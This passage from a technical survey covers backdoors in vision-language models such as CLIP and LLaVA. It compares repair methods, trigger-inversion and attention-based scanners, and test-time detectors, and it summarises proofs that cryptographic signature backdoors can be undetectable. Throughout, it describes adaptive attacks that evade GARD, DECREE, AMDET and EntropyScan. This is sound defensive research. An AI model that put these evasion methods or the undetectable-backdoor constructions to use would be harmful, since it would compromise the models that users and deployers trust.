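$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.8\,\big[1-\cos(f(x^{g}), \bar f(x))\big] + 0.8\,\big[1-\cos(f(x^{p}), \bar f(x))\big]$$

The bar means that the clean embedding is held fixed. Otherwise the encoder could reduce the loss by moving the clean embedding toward the perturbed ones. Training recomputes the perturbations as the weights change, so they continue to target whatever sensitivity remains.

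The clean data consists of 20,000 labeled ImageNet images, 20 per class, with captions made from a template. The table gives attack success after each repair in the ViT-B/32 tests by Wang and colleagues. The SIG attack adds a wave-like signal to the image.

| Repair | Clean data | BadNets | SIG | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.92% | 99.55% | 99.94% | 99.56% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 500,000 CC3M pairs | 44.09% | 22.81% | 89.61% | 38.14% |
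| CleanCLIP | 500,000 CC3M pairs | 31.46% | 7.96% | 77.48% | 18.35% |
| PAR | 500,000 CC3M pairs | 41.16% | 43.16% | 19.59% | 11.81% |
| InverTune | 50,000 ImageNet images | 6.10% | 9.91% | 4.70% | 55.70% |
| GARD | 20,000 ImageNet images | 0.10% | 0.88% | 0.82% | 0.63% |

GARD kept attack success below 1% in all 12 combinations of six attacks and two encoders. Both of its perturbations are necessary. Without the patch perturbation, BadCLIP succeeded 99.84% of the time, and without the global perturbation, BadVision succeeded 36.63% of the time. Attack success after repair also stayed below 1% when attackers knew the method and either simulated GARD's updates while planting the backdoor or trained the encoder to hide the sensitivity that GARD looks for.

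GARD trains on ImageNet images, and Wang and colleagues also measure accuracy on ImageNet, which partly hides the accuracy lost to the defense. Ordinary contrastive training on the same images raised the BadCLIP model's accuracy from 60.58% to 62.66%, while with GARD it was 61.01%. The loss is clearer in image-text retrieval, where GARD trained on 20,000 pairs from CC3M. Clean retrieval accuracy fell from 81.12% to 73.45% for the SIG model and from 81.20% to 76.42% for the BadVision model.

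### Restoring the projector of a generative VLM

Clean fine-tuning is just as unreliable for generative VLMs. Liu and colleagues planted six backdoors in the projectors of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, a newer VLM with several projector modules, then trained the projectors on clean data for two epochs. On LLaVA captioning, this removed the blended and WaNet backdoors but left BadNets with a 99.36% attack success rate. On Qwen3-VL question answering, it removed WaNet, but the share of correct answers fell from 80.43% to 0.20%.

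Their own method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), starts from the finding that backdoored projectors are unusually fragile. Small changes to the weights increase the loss on clean examples more than the same changes do in a clean projector. PSR uses this to decide which channels to reset. It multiplies the output of each channel i by θ_i(1 + δ_i), where θ_i is a robustness score between 0 and 1 and δ_i is a disturbance of at most 1.6%. The model's own weights stay fixed while PSR alternates between

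$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\delta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\theta}\; L(\theta,\delta^{*}) + \lambda_1 L(\theta,0) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i$$

The first step finds the disturbance that most harms performance on clean examples. The second lowers the scores of channels that make the model vulnerable to it, while the middle term protects normal performance. After 1,000 rounds on 256 clean examples, PSR resets the 30% of channels with the lowest scores in each layer to their weights from the pretrained projector.

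Attack success was at most 1.70% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Performance on clean inputs mostly held up. The clear exception was LLaVA's question-answering score under VLOOD, an attack trained on data from outside the model's usual task. The score was already down to 41.60 before the repair and fell to 26.57 after it.

PSR's channel selection does not always outperform random selection. On LLaVA captions with a BadNets backdoor, restoring the same number of channels at random reduced attack success to 0.66%, slightly better than PSR's 0.84%. On Qwen3-VL, random restoration left the same attack at 53.52%, compared with 0.90% for PSR. Choosing the right channels matters for Qwen3-VL's more complicated projector, but on LLaVA much of the benefit can come from having trustworthy weights to copy.

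Restoring every channel removed the backdoor completely in the four attacks that Liu and colleagues tested this way on Qwen3-VL, because it undid the whole fine-tuning run. The CIDEr score then fell to 68.84, compared with 123 to 126 after partial restoration. A defender with enough clean data could instead start again from the pretrained projector and fine-tune it on that data. PSR is useful when the defender lacks the data or wants to avoid fine-tuning again.

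Attackers who simulated the full PSR procedure during training did little better, with success rates of at most 2.94% after repair. But every backdoor in these experiments was in the projector. PSR never changes the image encoder or the language model, so it can't directly repair a backdoor in either.

### Removing hijacked directions

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026) also compares the suspect weights with the pretrained ones, but examines directions of change instead of individual channels. Its method, OrthoPurify, computes the difference ΔW = W_suspect − W_pretrained, then uses singular value decomposition to split it into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for.

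In the backdoored LLaVA projectors, most of the leading directions of the fine-tuning update were within 30 degrees of those in a model fine-tuned on clean data, but one was always more than 70 degrees away. The paper calls this direction hijacked because the update's total size and spread look normal and only its orientation differs. Removing the direction reduced attack success to near zero. Keeping only that direction and discarding the rest of the update also gave a low success rate, so the backdoor depends on the ordinary task training in the rest of the update.

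A defender has no clean fine-tuned model to compare with, so OrthoPurify approximates one by fine-tuning the pretrained weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This model is far from fully trained, but its leading directions stabilize very quickly. Within two steps, the hijacked directions found with it had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a properly trained clean model.

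OrthoPurify then marks every direction more than 50 degrees from the clean reference as hijacked. If the columns of D are these directions, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

If one row of the weight change is (3, 4) and the hijacked direction is (1, 0), the formula subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4), the part of the change perpendicular to the hijacked direction.

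Attack success was 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered the same two models, two tasks and six attack types used to test PSR. For LLaVA captioning, eight clean examples were enough to reach 0% in the four attacks where the paper varied the number of examples. The method also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned all of LLaVA. Against BadVision, which puts its backdoor in the image encoder, attack success fell from 96.88% to 6.84%. A clean model gave the "attack" output 2.73% of the time, so the backdoor may account for most, but not all, of the remaining 6.84%.

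An attacker who knows the method can penalize weight changes outside the clean directions. The defender then has to lower the threshold, and at 20 degrees OrthoPurify still removed every working backdoor. Because a defender would have to choose this setting without knowing about the attack, the paper recommends the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance, which the defender can measure without the trigger.

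The OrthoPurify and PSR papers report very different results for clean fine-tuning. For LLaVA captions with a blended trigger, attack success after clean fine-tuning was 93.16% in the OrthoPurify paper and 0% in the PSR paper. For WaNet, the figures were 96.29% and 0%. Both papers used the same models, task and target phrase, so the outcome must depend on details such as the poisoning rate or the length of training. Knowing which attack was used is therefore not enough to predict whether a backdoor will survive clean fine-tuning.

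Both methods also assume that the pretrained original is clean. If an attacker poisoned the original, the suspect and pretrained weights share the backdoor, so it doesn't appear in ΔW. OrthoPurify would then have nothing to remove, and PSR would copy backdoored weights back into the projector. The dual-encoder repairs avoid this problem because they don't need the original, but they need far more clean data.

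### Whether a low success rate means the backdoor is gone

Class-wise prompt tuning is the clearest counterexample, because it reaches 0.39% while the image encoder keeps the backdoor.

Methods that change the weights can also leave a backdoor that another task exposes. Wang and colleagues tested repaired ViT-B/32 models on both classification and image-text retrieval. After PAR, the BadCLIP trigger worked 19.59% of the time in classification but 99.34% of the time in retrieval, compared with 100% without repair. A defender who checked only classification would have concluded that PAR had removed most of the backdoor.

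Traces of a backdoor can also remain inside a repaired model. In the CleanCLIP experiments, the embeddings of an image with and without a blended trigger had a cosine similarity of about 0.19 in the poisoned model, about 0.72 after the repair, and 0.80 in a model never trained on poisoned data. GARD brought the corresponding similarity to 0.993 for BadCLIP but only to 0.817 for BadVision, although both attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Any visible pattern moves an embedding a little, so a remaining shift does not prove that the backdoor still works. But these results show that two repairs with nearly identical attack success rates can leave the encoder in quite different states.

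The OrthoPurify paper makes the stronger claim that a repair can stop an attack while leaving nearly all of its trace in the weights. It measures that trace as the squared size of the weight change along the hijacked directions, and reports the share that remains after a repair. The four older repairs it tested all left at least 93%, including Fine-Pruning, which had cut the BadNets trigger's success rate to 0.59% on LLaVA captions. OrthoPurify left at most 17%.

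The measure favors OrthoPurify, which removes the component being measured. The hijacked direction has little effect without the rest of the update, so a repair could leave it in place and still disable the backdoor by changing the surrounding weights. The 93% figure is therefore good evidence that the older repairs leave some of this component behind, but weaker evidence that an attacker could use it.

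A more direct test would be to train the repaired model a little further, on ordinary data or with a few poisoned examples, and check whether the trigger starts working sooner than it does in a clean model given the same training. Testing variants of the trigger and several tasks would also help. Without such tests, a low attack success rate supports only the conclusion that this trigger no longer works on this task.

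### What each method requires

All these repairs need the weights and the ability to compute gradients, but none needs the original training set. Their other requirements vary widely.

| Method | What it changes | Clean data in the tests | Trusted original | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | Both encoders | 100,000 to 500,000 pairs | Not needed | Pretraining did not already use the self-supervised loss |
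| PAR | The model's weights | 500,000 pairs | Not needed | Clean fine-tuning can work without strong augmentation |
| InverTune | Selected neurons | 50,000 images | Not needed | A local patch reveals the target |
| Class-wise prompt tuning | Prompt vectors for each class | 16 labeled images per class | Not needed | The model will only sort images into known classes |
| GARD | The model's weights | 20,000 labeled images | Not needed | A patch or a faint global change exposes the backdoor |
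| PSR | 30% of the projector's channels | 256 examples | The pretrained projector | The backdoor is in the projector |
| OrthoPurify | The fine-tuned weight matrices | 64 examples | The pretrained weights | The backdoor entered during fine-tuning |

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than data. On one consumer graphics card, GARD took about 43 minutes, InverTune 93 minutes and CleanCLIP, with its 500,000 pairs, just over three and a half hours. But GARD becomes unreliable with fewer images. With 1,000, one per class, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 14.62% of the time and the BadVision attack 87.59%.

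The repair data must also be free of poisoned images. Wang and colleagues added images with the BadCLIP trigger and the target's label to GARD's 20,000 repair images. Attack success after repair was 19.03% with one poisoned image, 68.68% with two, and 98.80% with 20. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so a defender who collected the repair images from the web would have had no sign that the repair had failed. CleanCLIP may tolerate contamination better. Verma and colleagues found that it could still clean models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone when a few poisoned examples remained in the repair data, but they did not use the same attack.

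## Model detection: deciding whether a finished model is backdoored

Repairing a model requires clean data and can fail without any visible sign, so anyone who downloads a checkpoint has reason to check it for a backdoor first. The defender must do this without knowing the trigger or the target, without having seen a triggered input, and usually without the training data.

A defender can search for an input that acts like a trigger, or look for signs of poisoning in how the model handles ordinary inputs. The dual-encoder detectors described here search for triggers. Those for generative VLMs look for signs of poisoning instead, because a model that writes free text has no fixed list of outputs for a search to target.

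### DECREE: a pattern that makes images look alike

Neural Cleanse applies trigger inversion to classifiers, running one search per class. An encoder has no classes, but a defender could scan a classifier trained on its embeddings. This is unreliable because the classifier may have no class for the attacker's target, as Feng, Tao and colleagues showed in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023). They backdoored an image encoder, using a picture of the digit one as the target, and trained three classifiers on its embeddings. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the classifier for house numbers but missed it in those for everyday objects and traffic signs, which had no class for the digit.

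DECREE scans the encoder directly. It relies on a backdoored encoder producing very similar embeddings for images that contain the trigger. In one such encoder, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 varied images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

DECREE looks for the smallest pattern that has this effect. Let t be the pattern and m a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With f for the encoder, the search is

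$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t, \qquad \min_{m,\,t} \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{average}_{p,q}\,\cos\big(f(x'_p),\, f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

where p and q run over the images in a batch. A solution exists for every encoder, because replacing each picture entirely with t makes all the embeddings identical. Only the size of the smallest pattern is informative. DECREE divides that size by the largest possible one and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. A solid patch covering 5% of the picture would score about 0.05.

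Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 333 of them backdoored. It missed three backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. All three missed encoders were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions instead of an image. Several captions can express the same target, so the triggered images cluster less tightly. DECREE needs only unlabeled images, which can come from a different dataset than the training data.

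The test favored strong backdoors, since attacks with an image target were included only if they succeeded at least 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may fail on stealthier attacks and on triggers spread over the whole picture. They also tested an attacker who trains the encoder to keep triggered images apart. The smallest pattern then measured 0.14, above the threshold, so the encoder passed as clean, but attack success fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues treat this drop as a sign of robustness, but a trigger that escapes detection and works about 70% of the time would still be useful to many attackers.

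### CLIP-Inspector: one search per class

DECREE can't find a backdoor outside the encoder. In one form of prompt tuning, a small added network generates prompt vectors for each image while both CLIP encoders stay frozen. A dishonest company that tunes the model for a customer can put the backdoor in that network. *CLIP-Inspector* therefore scans the whole classifier and, like Neural Cleanse, runs a separate search for every class.

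Its search differs from DECREE's in what it limits. The pattern δ may change every pixel, but by no more than 4 of the 255 brightness levels, so it can imitate an invisible trigger. For each candidate class c, the method looks for the pattern that most increases the lead of c over its strongest competitor:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 4/255} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \Big[ s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \ne c} s_{c'}(x+\delta) \Big]$$

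Here s_c is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class c, and D is a set of 1,000 unlabeled images of unrelated things. Unrelated images are suitable because these backdoors also work on images of things the model was never tuned to classify.

To separate a real trigger from a harmless pattern, CLIP-Inspector measures how often each pattern works on new images and how low its optimization loss was. Size can't separate them because every pattern has the same size limit. CLIP-Inspector standardizes the success rate and the loss across the classes, subtracts the loss from the success rate, and standardizes the result again. It flags the model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the mean.

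This rule can't detect a backdoor in a classifier with four or fewer classes, however obvious the backdoor is. The threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, but among K classes no value can be more than √(K−1) standard deviations above it. To use the rule on such a classifier, an auditor would have to add decoy class names.

The tests covered ten image datasets, with one clean and four backdoored models for each. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly (94%), and its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. Since 40 of the models were backdoored, a detector that labeled every model backdoored would have scored 80%. CLIP-Inspector detected 38 of the 40 and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models, but ten clean models are too few to estimate a false positive rate reliably. The errors came from datasets of aircraft, textures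 and satellite images, whose classes are hard to tell apart even without a backdoor.

One of the four attacks is called BadCLIP, but it is not the patch-based BadCLIP used to test CleanCLIP and GARD. In an adaptive version, the attacker trained the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close approximations. This lowered the attack's success rate by 30% to 40%, and CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoor. The recovered patterns can also guide repair, as they do in InverTune. Fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that carried the pattern reduced average attack success from 84.37% to 6.10%.

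### AMDET: a trigger in the text

Text triggers are harder to invert than image triggers because words are discrete, so an optimizer can't adjust them in small steps as it can pixel values. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of V tokens (words or word-pieces) gives V^k possible triggers of length k, and the defender doesn't know k.

AMDET, by Wang and colleagues, avoids the problem by optimizing an embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the model, without requiring it to match any real word. It uses an effect they call feature assimilation. When "zzzz" is the trigger, for example, a backdoored text encoder gives all the tokens in "zzzz a man with glasses" nearly the same representation. Their average cosine similarity is typically around 0.8, well above that of ordinary prompts. Most attention in a benign encoder goes to the marker that opens every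 text, but in a backdoored one it shifts to the trigger, whose meaning then overrides that of the other words.

The scan inserts one trainable vector v at the start of 4,000 ordinary prompts and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{assimilation}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{deviation}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The first term makes the token representations in each prompt more alike. The second moves the encoder's output away from what it was without v. The third moves it away from the output of an anchor model, a version of the same encoder that the defender assumes to be benign. A backdoor added by later fine-tuning should affect only the suspect model. Without the third term, AMDET detected none of the backdoored models in an ablation test.

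Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 3,600 text encoders, half of them backdoored and half fine-tuned on harmless captions. The encoders came from CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer texts) and SigLIP (a similar model trained with a different loss). The triggers were one to 15 tokens long. AMDET reached an average F1 of 89.90% and took five to six minutes per scan on one consumer graphics card.

AMDET missed about a fifth of the backdoored SigLIP encoders but flagged none of the benign ones. It missed fewer of the backdoored CLIP encoders, about 9%, but the reported precision implies that it flagged about 13% of the benign ones.

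### Natural backdoors in the official CLIP

Some of the false alarms come from backdoor-like behavior that nobody is known to have planted. When Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP, it also found a vector that dominated the rest of the prompt. They loaded the vector into an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, and the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever else was in the prompt. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation, the kind of pattern that InverTune computes to find an attacker's target.

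AMDET tries to exclude such cases by moving the vector it has found, v, in small steps along two directions and measuring how the loss changes. In backdoored models, the loss forms a smooth, symmetrical bowl, probably because the attacker deliberately shaped that region during training. Around natural features, the surface is uneven. AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of its curvature measurements are positive, meaning the surface bends upward. In an ablation test, lowering this requirement to 60% raised recall from 97.33% to 100% but cut precision from 75.65% to 63.43%.

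Any definition of a backdoored model based only on behavior would include the official CLIP, which has a hidden response to a particular signal and otherwise performs normally, even though no attacker chose the signal or the response. A scanner cannot observe whether an attacker chose them, and the shape of the loss surface is at best indirect evidence of how the behavior arose. An attacker who knew about the test might train a backdoor with an uneven surface. Wang and colleagues tested only an attacker who tried to suppress assimilation, and AMDET still detected at least 96% of those models.

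Triggers that models learn by accident from their training data fall between the two cases. The repeated birthday-cake caption in CC3M apparently taught CLIP models one such trigger. Since the models learned it from many similar examples, much as they would learn a planted trigger, it might well produce a smooth bowl, and the test would then flag it as a deliberate backdoor.

Whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally matters more to some users than to others. A customer who suspects a supplier needs evidence that someone planted the trigger, while a company about to deploy the model needs to know whether an outsider could exploit it, whatever its origin. The vector in the official CLIP may not correspond to anything a user can type, so it is mainly a risk in software that accepts custom embeddings. A natural trigger for an image encoder is a pattern of pixels, so anyone who finds it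 can use it. It seems best to reserve "backdoored" for planted behavior and to report natural triggers separately, as vulnerabilities.

### EntropyScan: attention on ordinary pictures

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, detect backdoors in generative VLMs without using a trigger. They argue that poisoned training disturbs how a model connects images with text, and that the disturbance appears even on clean images. The disturbance was strongest in the first layer of the language model, where image and text first mix.

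EntropyScan takes the attention that the last token pays to each image region and rescales it to sum to 1. With p_j as the share for region j, it computes a form of Tsallis entropy:

$$H = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

H is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75 if attention is spread evenly over four regions, and 0 if it all goes to one region. BYE, the data-screening method, also measures attention entropy, but it looks for a collapse on training examples that contain the trigger. EntropyScan compares the suspect model with the official model of the same architecture on 200 clean images, and a change in either direction counts as a sign of a backdoor.

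For each image, the method measures how far the suspect model's entropy and the official model's entropy each lie from the official model's typical value, in units of the official model's standard deviation. It then calculates the AUROC for telling the two models apart by these distances, and classifies the suspect model as backdoored if the AUROC is 0.8 or more.

The tests covered 96 backdoored and 96 benign versions of LLaVA and Otter and used three attacks. The method flagged no benign models, and its recall was 97.3%. A scan took about four seconds on four graphics cards. The reported F1 of 98.5% is probably an accuracy figure, because a baseline that caught no backdoored models in one setting has an "F1" of 0.5 there. The method's true F1 would be almost the same, about 98.6%, but the baselines look better in the table than they should.

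Ge and colleagues trained each benign model with the same settings as a backdoored counterpart, so EntropyScan can't be detecting fine-tuning in general. But the benign models had only two epochs of light fine-tuning. A benign model adapted to X-rays over a much longer run might also distribute its attention differently from the official model, and the experiments don't show whether EntropyScan would flag it.

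Weak backdoors are harder to detect. With 0.14% of the data poisoned, the ShadowCast attack succeeded 16.2% of the time, and EntropyScan's AUROC was 0.766. With 5.71% poisoned, the attack succeeded 94.5% of the time, and the AUROC was 1.000. An adaptive attacker can also train the model to keep its first-layer entropy normal. This lowered the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.813, but it also lowered attack success from 80.9% to 70.3%. The 0.813 appears to be an average of the values that Ge and colleagues compare with the 0.8 threshold. If so, a slightly more determined attacker could escape detection.

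### HalluProbe: the word that keeps coming back

HalluProbe, published in November 2026, looks for traces of the backdoor's target word in the model's mistakes. Guo and colleagues reason that poisoned training makes this word more likely even when the trigger is absent. The picture normally overrides this tendency, but if the picture is hard to see, the tendency has more influence and the model may output the target word.

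The method therefore adds heavy noise to each of 100 clean images and combines the model's raw next-token scores ℓ for the noisy and original versions:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = (1+\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{noisy}} - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{original}}$$

The tests used λ = 1. Suppose a model is describing a picture of a tennis player, and "person" scores 9 with the original picture and 6 with the noisy one, while "dog" scores 3 and 5. The amplified scores are 2 × 6 − 9 = 3 for "person" and 2 × 5 − 3 = 7 for "dog", so the model writes that a dog is playing tennis.

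Some words in the amplified description are not hallucinations. To filter them out, HalluProbe generates a second description with an existing technique that suppresses hallucinations, and keeps only the tokens that appear in the amplified description but not in the second one. It pools these tokens over all the images. The score is the share of the most common token minus the share of the second most common, and HalluProbe classifies the model as backdoored if the score is above 0.023.

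The table works this out for three invented models, each with a pool of 200 tokens.

| Invented model | Most common token | Second most common | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, target "dog" | "dog", 18 times | "wall", 7 times | (18 − 7)/200 = 0.055 | Backdoored |
| Clean | "wall", 7 times | "red", 6 times | (7 − 6)/200 = 0.005 | Clean |
| Backdoored, targets "dog" and "cat" | "dog", 18 times | "cat", 17 times | (18 − 17)/200 = 0.005 | Clean (wrong) |

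In the last row, two equally strong targets cancel each other out in the score, even though both stand far above the ordinary words. An attacker who balanced several targets might therefore avoid detection. Guo and colleagues tested MTAttack, which plants several targets at once, and still reached 91.67% to 95.83% accuracy because one target dominated, though they don't know why it did.

HalluProbe's accuracy averaged about 93% across three VLMs and six attacks. It was just under 90% in four of the 18 combinations, three of which used a trigger that shifts the colors of the whole image. The number of false alarms for each VLM is the same for every attack, which suggests the comparisons reuse the same 24 clean checkpoints per VLM. If so, HalluProbe flagged five of 72 clean models, or about 7%.

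All the attacks in these tests replace one object word with another, such as "person" with "dog". The score suits this kind of target well, but it has less signal when a backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests or when the malicious text changes with every picture, because no single word needs to recur. EntropyScan's tests included one attack that disables safety training, ImgTrojan, and EntropyScan detected every model backdoored with it. Nobody has yet compared the two detectors on the same checkpoints.

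### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

All these scanners rely on the attacker leaving some trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that under certain assumptions an attacker can leave none. In the paper's setting, a client pays an outside company to train a classifier, and a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's classifier from an honestly trained one.

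Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The argument runs as follows:

1. One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, and secure signature schemes follow from it.
2. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer.
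3. The altered and original classifiers can therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature.
4. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce such an input.

A tester who can only query the model will therefore never find a difference. The attacker, who has the key, can trigger the backdoor by changing a few insignificant details of any input, such as the last digits of the amount on a loan application.

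Trigger inversion fails against this backdoor even with full access to the weights, because finding a working trigger would require forging a signature. Each input needs its own signature, so there is no universal pattern to recover. However, the construction does not hide the signature checker, so someone who reads the network's structure may notice it.

The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data, but its assumptions are much narrower. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills a network's first layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows this procedure except that the random numbers come from a distribution with a secret direction built in. Adding that direction to an input flips the classifier's answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about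 lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

The theorem about full access does not cover VLMs, because they have many layers and gradient descent changes most of them during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this kind can survive further training. They do show that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent has no effect on it, which would protect a signature backdoor from repair by fine-tuning. But all the gradients of such a network are zero, which ought to alert anyone who tries to train it.

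Cryptographic backdoors can also be built into transformers, the networks used in most VLMs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes work by Draguns and others, who write cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer's weights and claim that even a defender with full access cannot activate the backdoor. This property is weaker than undetectability, since the defender might still recognize the circuit, but it is enough to defeat trigger inversion.

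### Replies to the theorems

A defender can instead try to remove backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a simple version, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, the averaging cancels the change. However, an attacker who expects the noise can make larger changes, and heavier noise degrades the answers to clean inputs. Later work by Goldwasser and others, from 2024, develops removal without detection as a separate defense. Kaneko considers it the natural choice when a defender can't obtain representative triggered inputs.

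In a second reply, Christiano, Hilton and others (2024) studied which classes of functions can be defended at all. In their game, an attacker picks a backdoored function from a known class, and the defender must recognize the trigger when it arrives as an input. They proved that the defender can win efficiently whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from a reasonable number of examples. If a strong form of program obfuscation is possible, the defender has no efficient strategy for the class of all circuits of moderate size. The positive result covers only detecting a trigger in an input, so it does not give the owner of a checkpoint a way to show that the whole model is free of backdoors.

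Kaneko adds a limit on the attacker, which applies when the model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule, and a defender with as many labeled examples could learn it the same way. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from such examples.

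Experiments on four text-only language models were consistent with this. The rule classified sequences of 16 numbers. When it depended on one secret position, the attacker's model separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. When it used a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, which is chance.

This result is of limited use to scanners because it gives the defender labeled examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar checkpoint doesn't have. Kaneko also tried to obtain such examples by trigger inversion on the backdoored model. This worked when the trigger was one or two strings and required more resources as the number of strings grew. When ten strings had to appear together, most runs failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

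### How much a verdict is worth

The theorems about undetectable backdoors affect a scanner's positive and negative verdicts differently. If DECREE or CLIP-Inspector recovers a pattern that redirects new images, anyone can test the pattern and confirm that the model has an exploitable weakness, regardless of the theorems. The pattern doesn't prove that someone planted the weakness, as the official CLIP shows. A positive verdict from EntropyScan is weaker because it shows only that the model is unusual.

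A negative verdict means that the scan did not find the kind of trace it looks for. It cannot rule out a backdoor planted by someone who had full control of the weights and knew enough cryptography. Empirical detection rates are a reasonable guide if the likely attacker can only slip mislabeled examples into a web dataset, because there is no known cryptographic barrier to detecting that kind of attack. If the likely attacker is a dishonest supplier of finished checkpoints, the rates show only how often the scanner catches suppliers who use published attacks.

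A client who orders a model can reduce this risk by controlling how it is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the client provides or can verify. Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation, and the approach works better when the supplier only rents out computing power than when the client is also paying for the supplier's expertise. It does not help someone who downloads an existing checkpoint.

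### What each method requires

None of the five scanners needs the original training data, a known trigger or any further training of the suspect model.

| Method | What it scans | Internal access | Clean data in the tests | Trusted model | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Image encoders | Weights and gradients | Unlabeled images | None | 15 to 20 seconds for small encoders |
| CLIP-Inspector | Prompt-tuned CLIP classifiers | Weights and gradients | 1,000 unlabeled images and a list of possible target classes | None | Under an hour for 50 classes |
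| AMDET | Text encoders | Weights and gradients | 4,000 prompts | An earlier or official version of the encoder | Between five and six minutes |
| EntropyScan | Generative VLMs | First-layer attention | 200 images | The official model of the same architecture | About four seconds |
| HalluProbe | Generative VLMs | Next-token scores and control of decoding | 100 unlabeled images | None, apart from known backdoored checkpoints used to set the threshold | About 32 minutes |

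Needing clean data is less of an obstacle for detection than for repair. AMDET detected more than 92% of backdoored CLIP encoders even when its prompts came from a chatbot. Relying on trusted models is a more serious limitation, because AMDET and EntropyScan, like PSR and OrthoPurify, can miss a backdoor that was already in the official release.

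## Inference-time detection: catching triggered inputs in use

In inference-time detection, the defender assumes that the model may be backdoored, whatever a model scan found, and checks each input for a trigger before acting on the output. One clear advantage over scanning is that, during an attack, the trigger is present in the input being tested.

Several detectors rely on the idea that a trigger largely determines the output, so the rest of the input matters less than it should. If a mark makes CLIP label a deer as a cat, the label should survive changes to the deer, the background or the wording of the captions, as long as the mark stays intact. These detectors therefore change other parts of the input and measure how the model responds. BDetCLIP changes the class descriptions, BackdoorIDS changes the picture, and Trap on Text changes the question.

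### BDetCLIP: changing the class descriptions

BDetCLIP, published at ICML 2025 as *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*, protects dual encoders used as classifiers. Before deployment, the defender uses a language model such as GPT-4 to write two kinds of text for every class. For "goldfish", the first kind consists of several accurate descriptions of the color, fins and scales. The second is an irrelevant sentence, for example about sunlight on a city street, which the defender adds to "A photo of a goldfish".

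With D_c as the average embedding of the accurate descriptions of class c, R_c as the embedding of the text with the irrelevant sentence, and s as cosine similarity, the score of an image x is

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{c} \big[\, s(x, D_c) - s(x, R_c) \,\big]$$

BDetCLIP flags the image if the score falls below a threshold. With only two classes, goldfish and banana, a clean goldfish picture might have similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 to the two goldfish texts and 0.12 and 0.10 to the two banana texts, for a score of 0.12. A goldfish picture with a banana trigger might have 0.15 and 0.14 for goldfish and 0.25 and 0.24 for banana. Its score is only 0.02, because the trigger has tied the image to the word "banana" and not to descriptions of a banana.

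*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* uses a related weakness, which is that a poisoned image matches the attacker's caption but not paraphrases of it. A benign image lies close to both its predicted caption and that caption's paraphrases.

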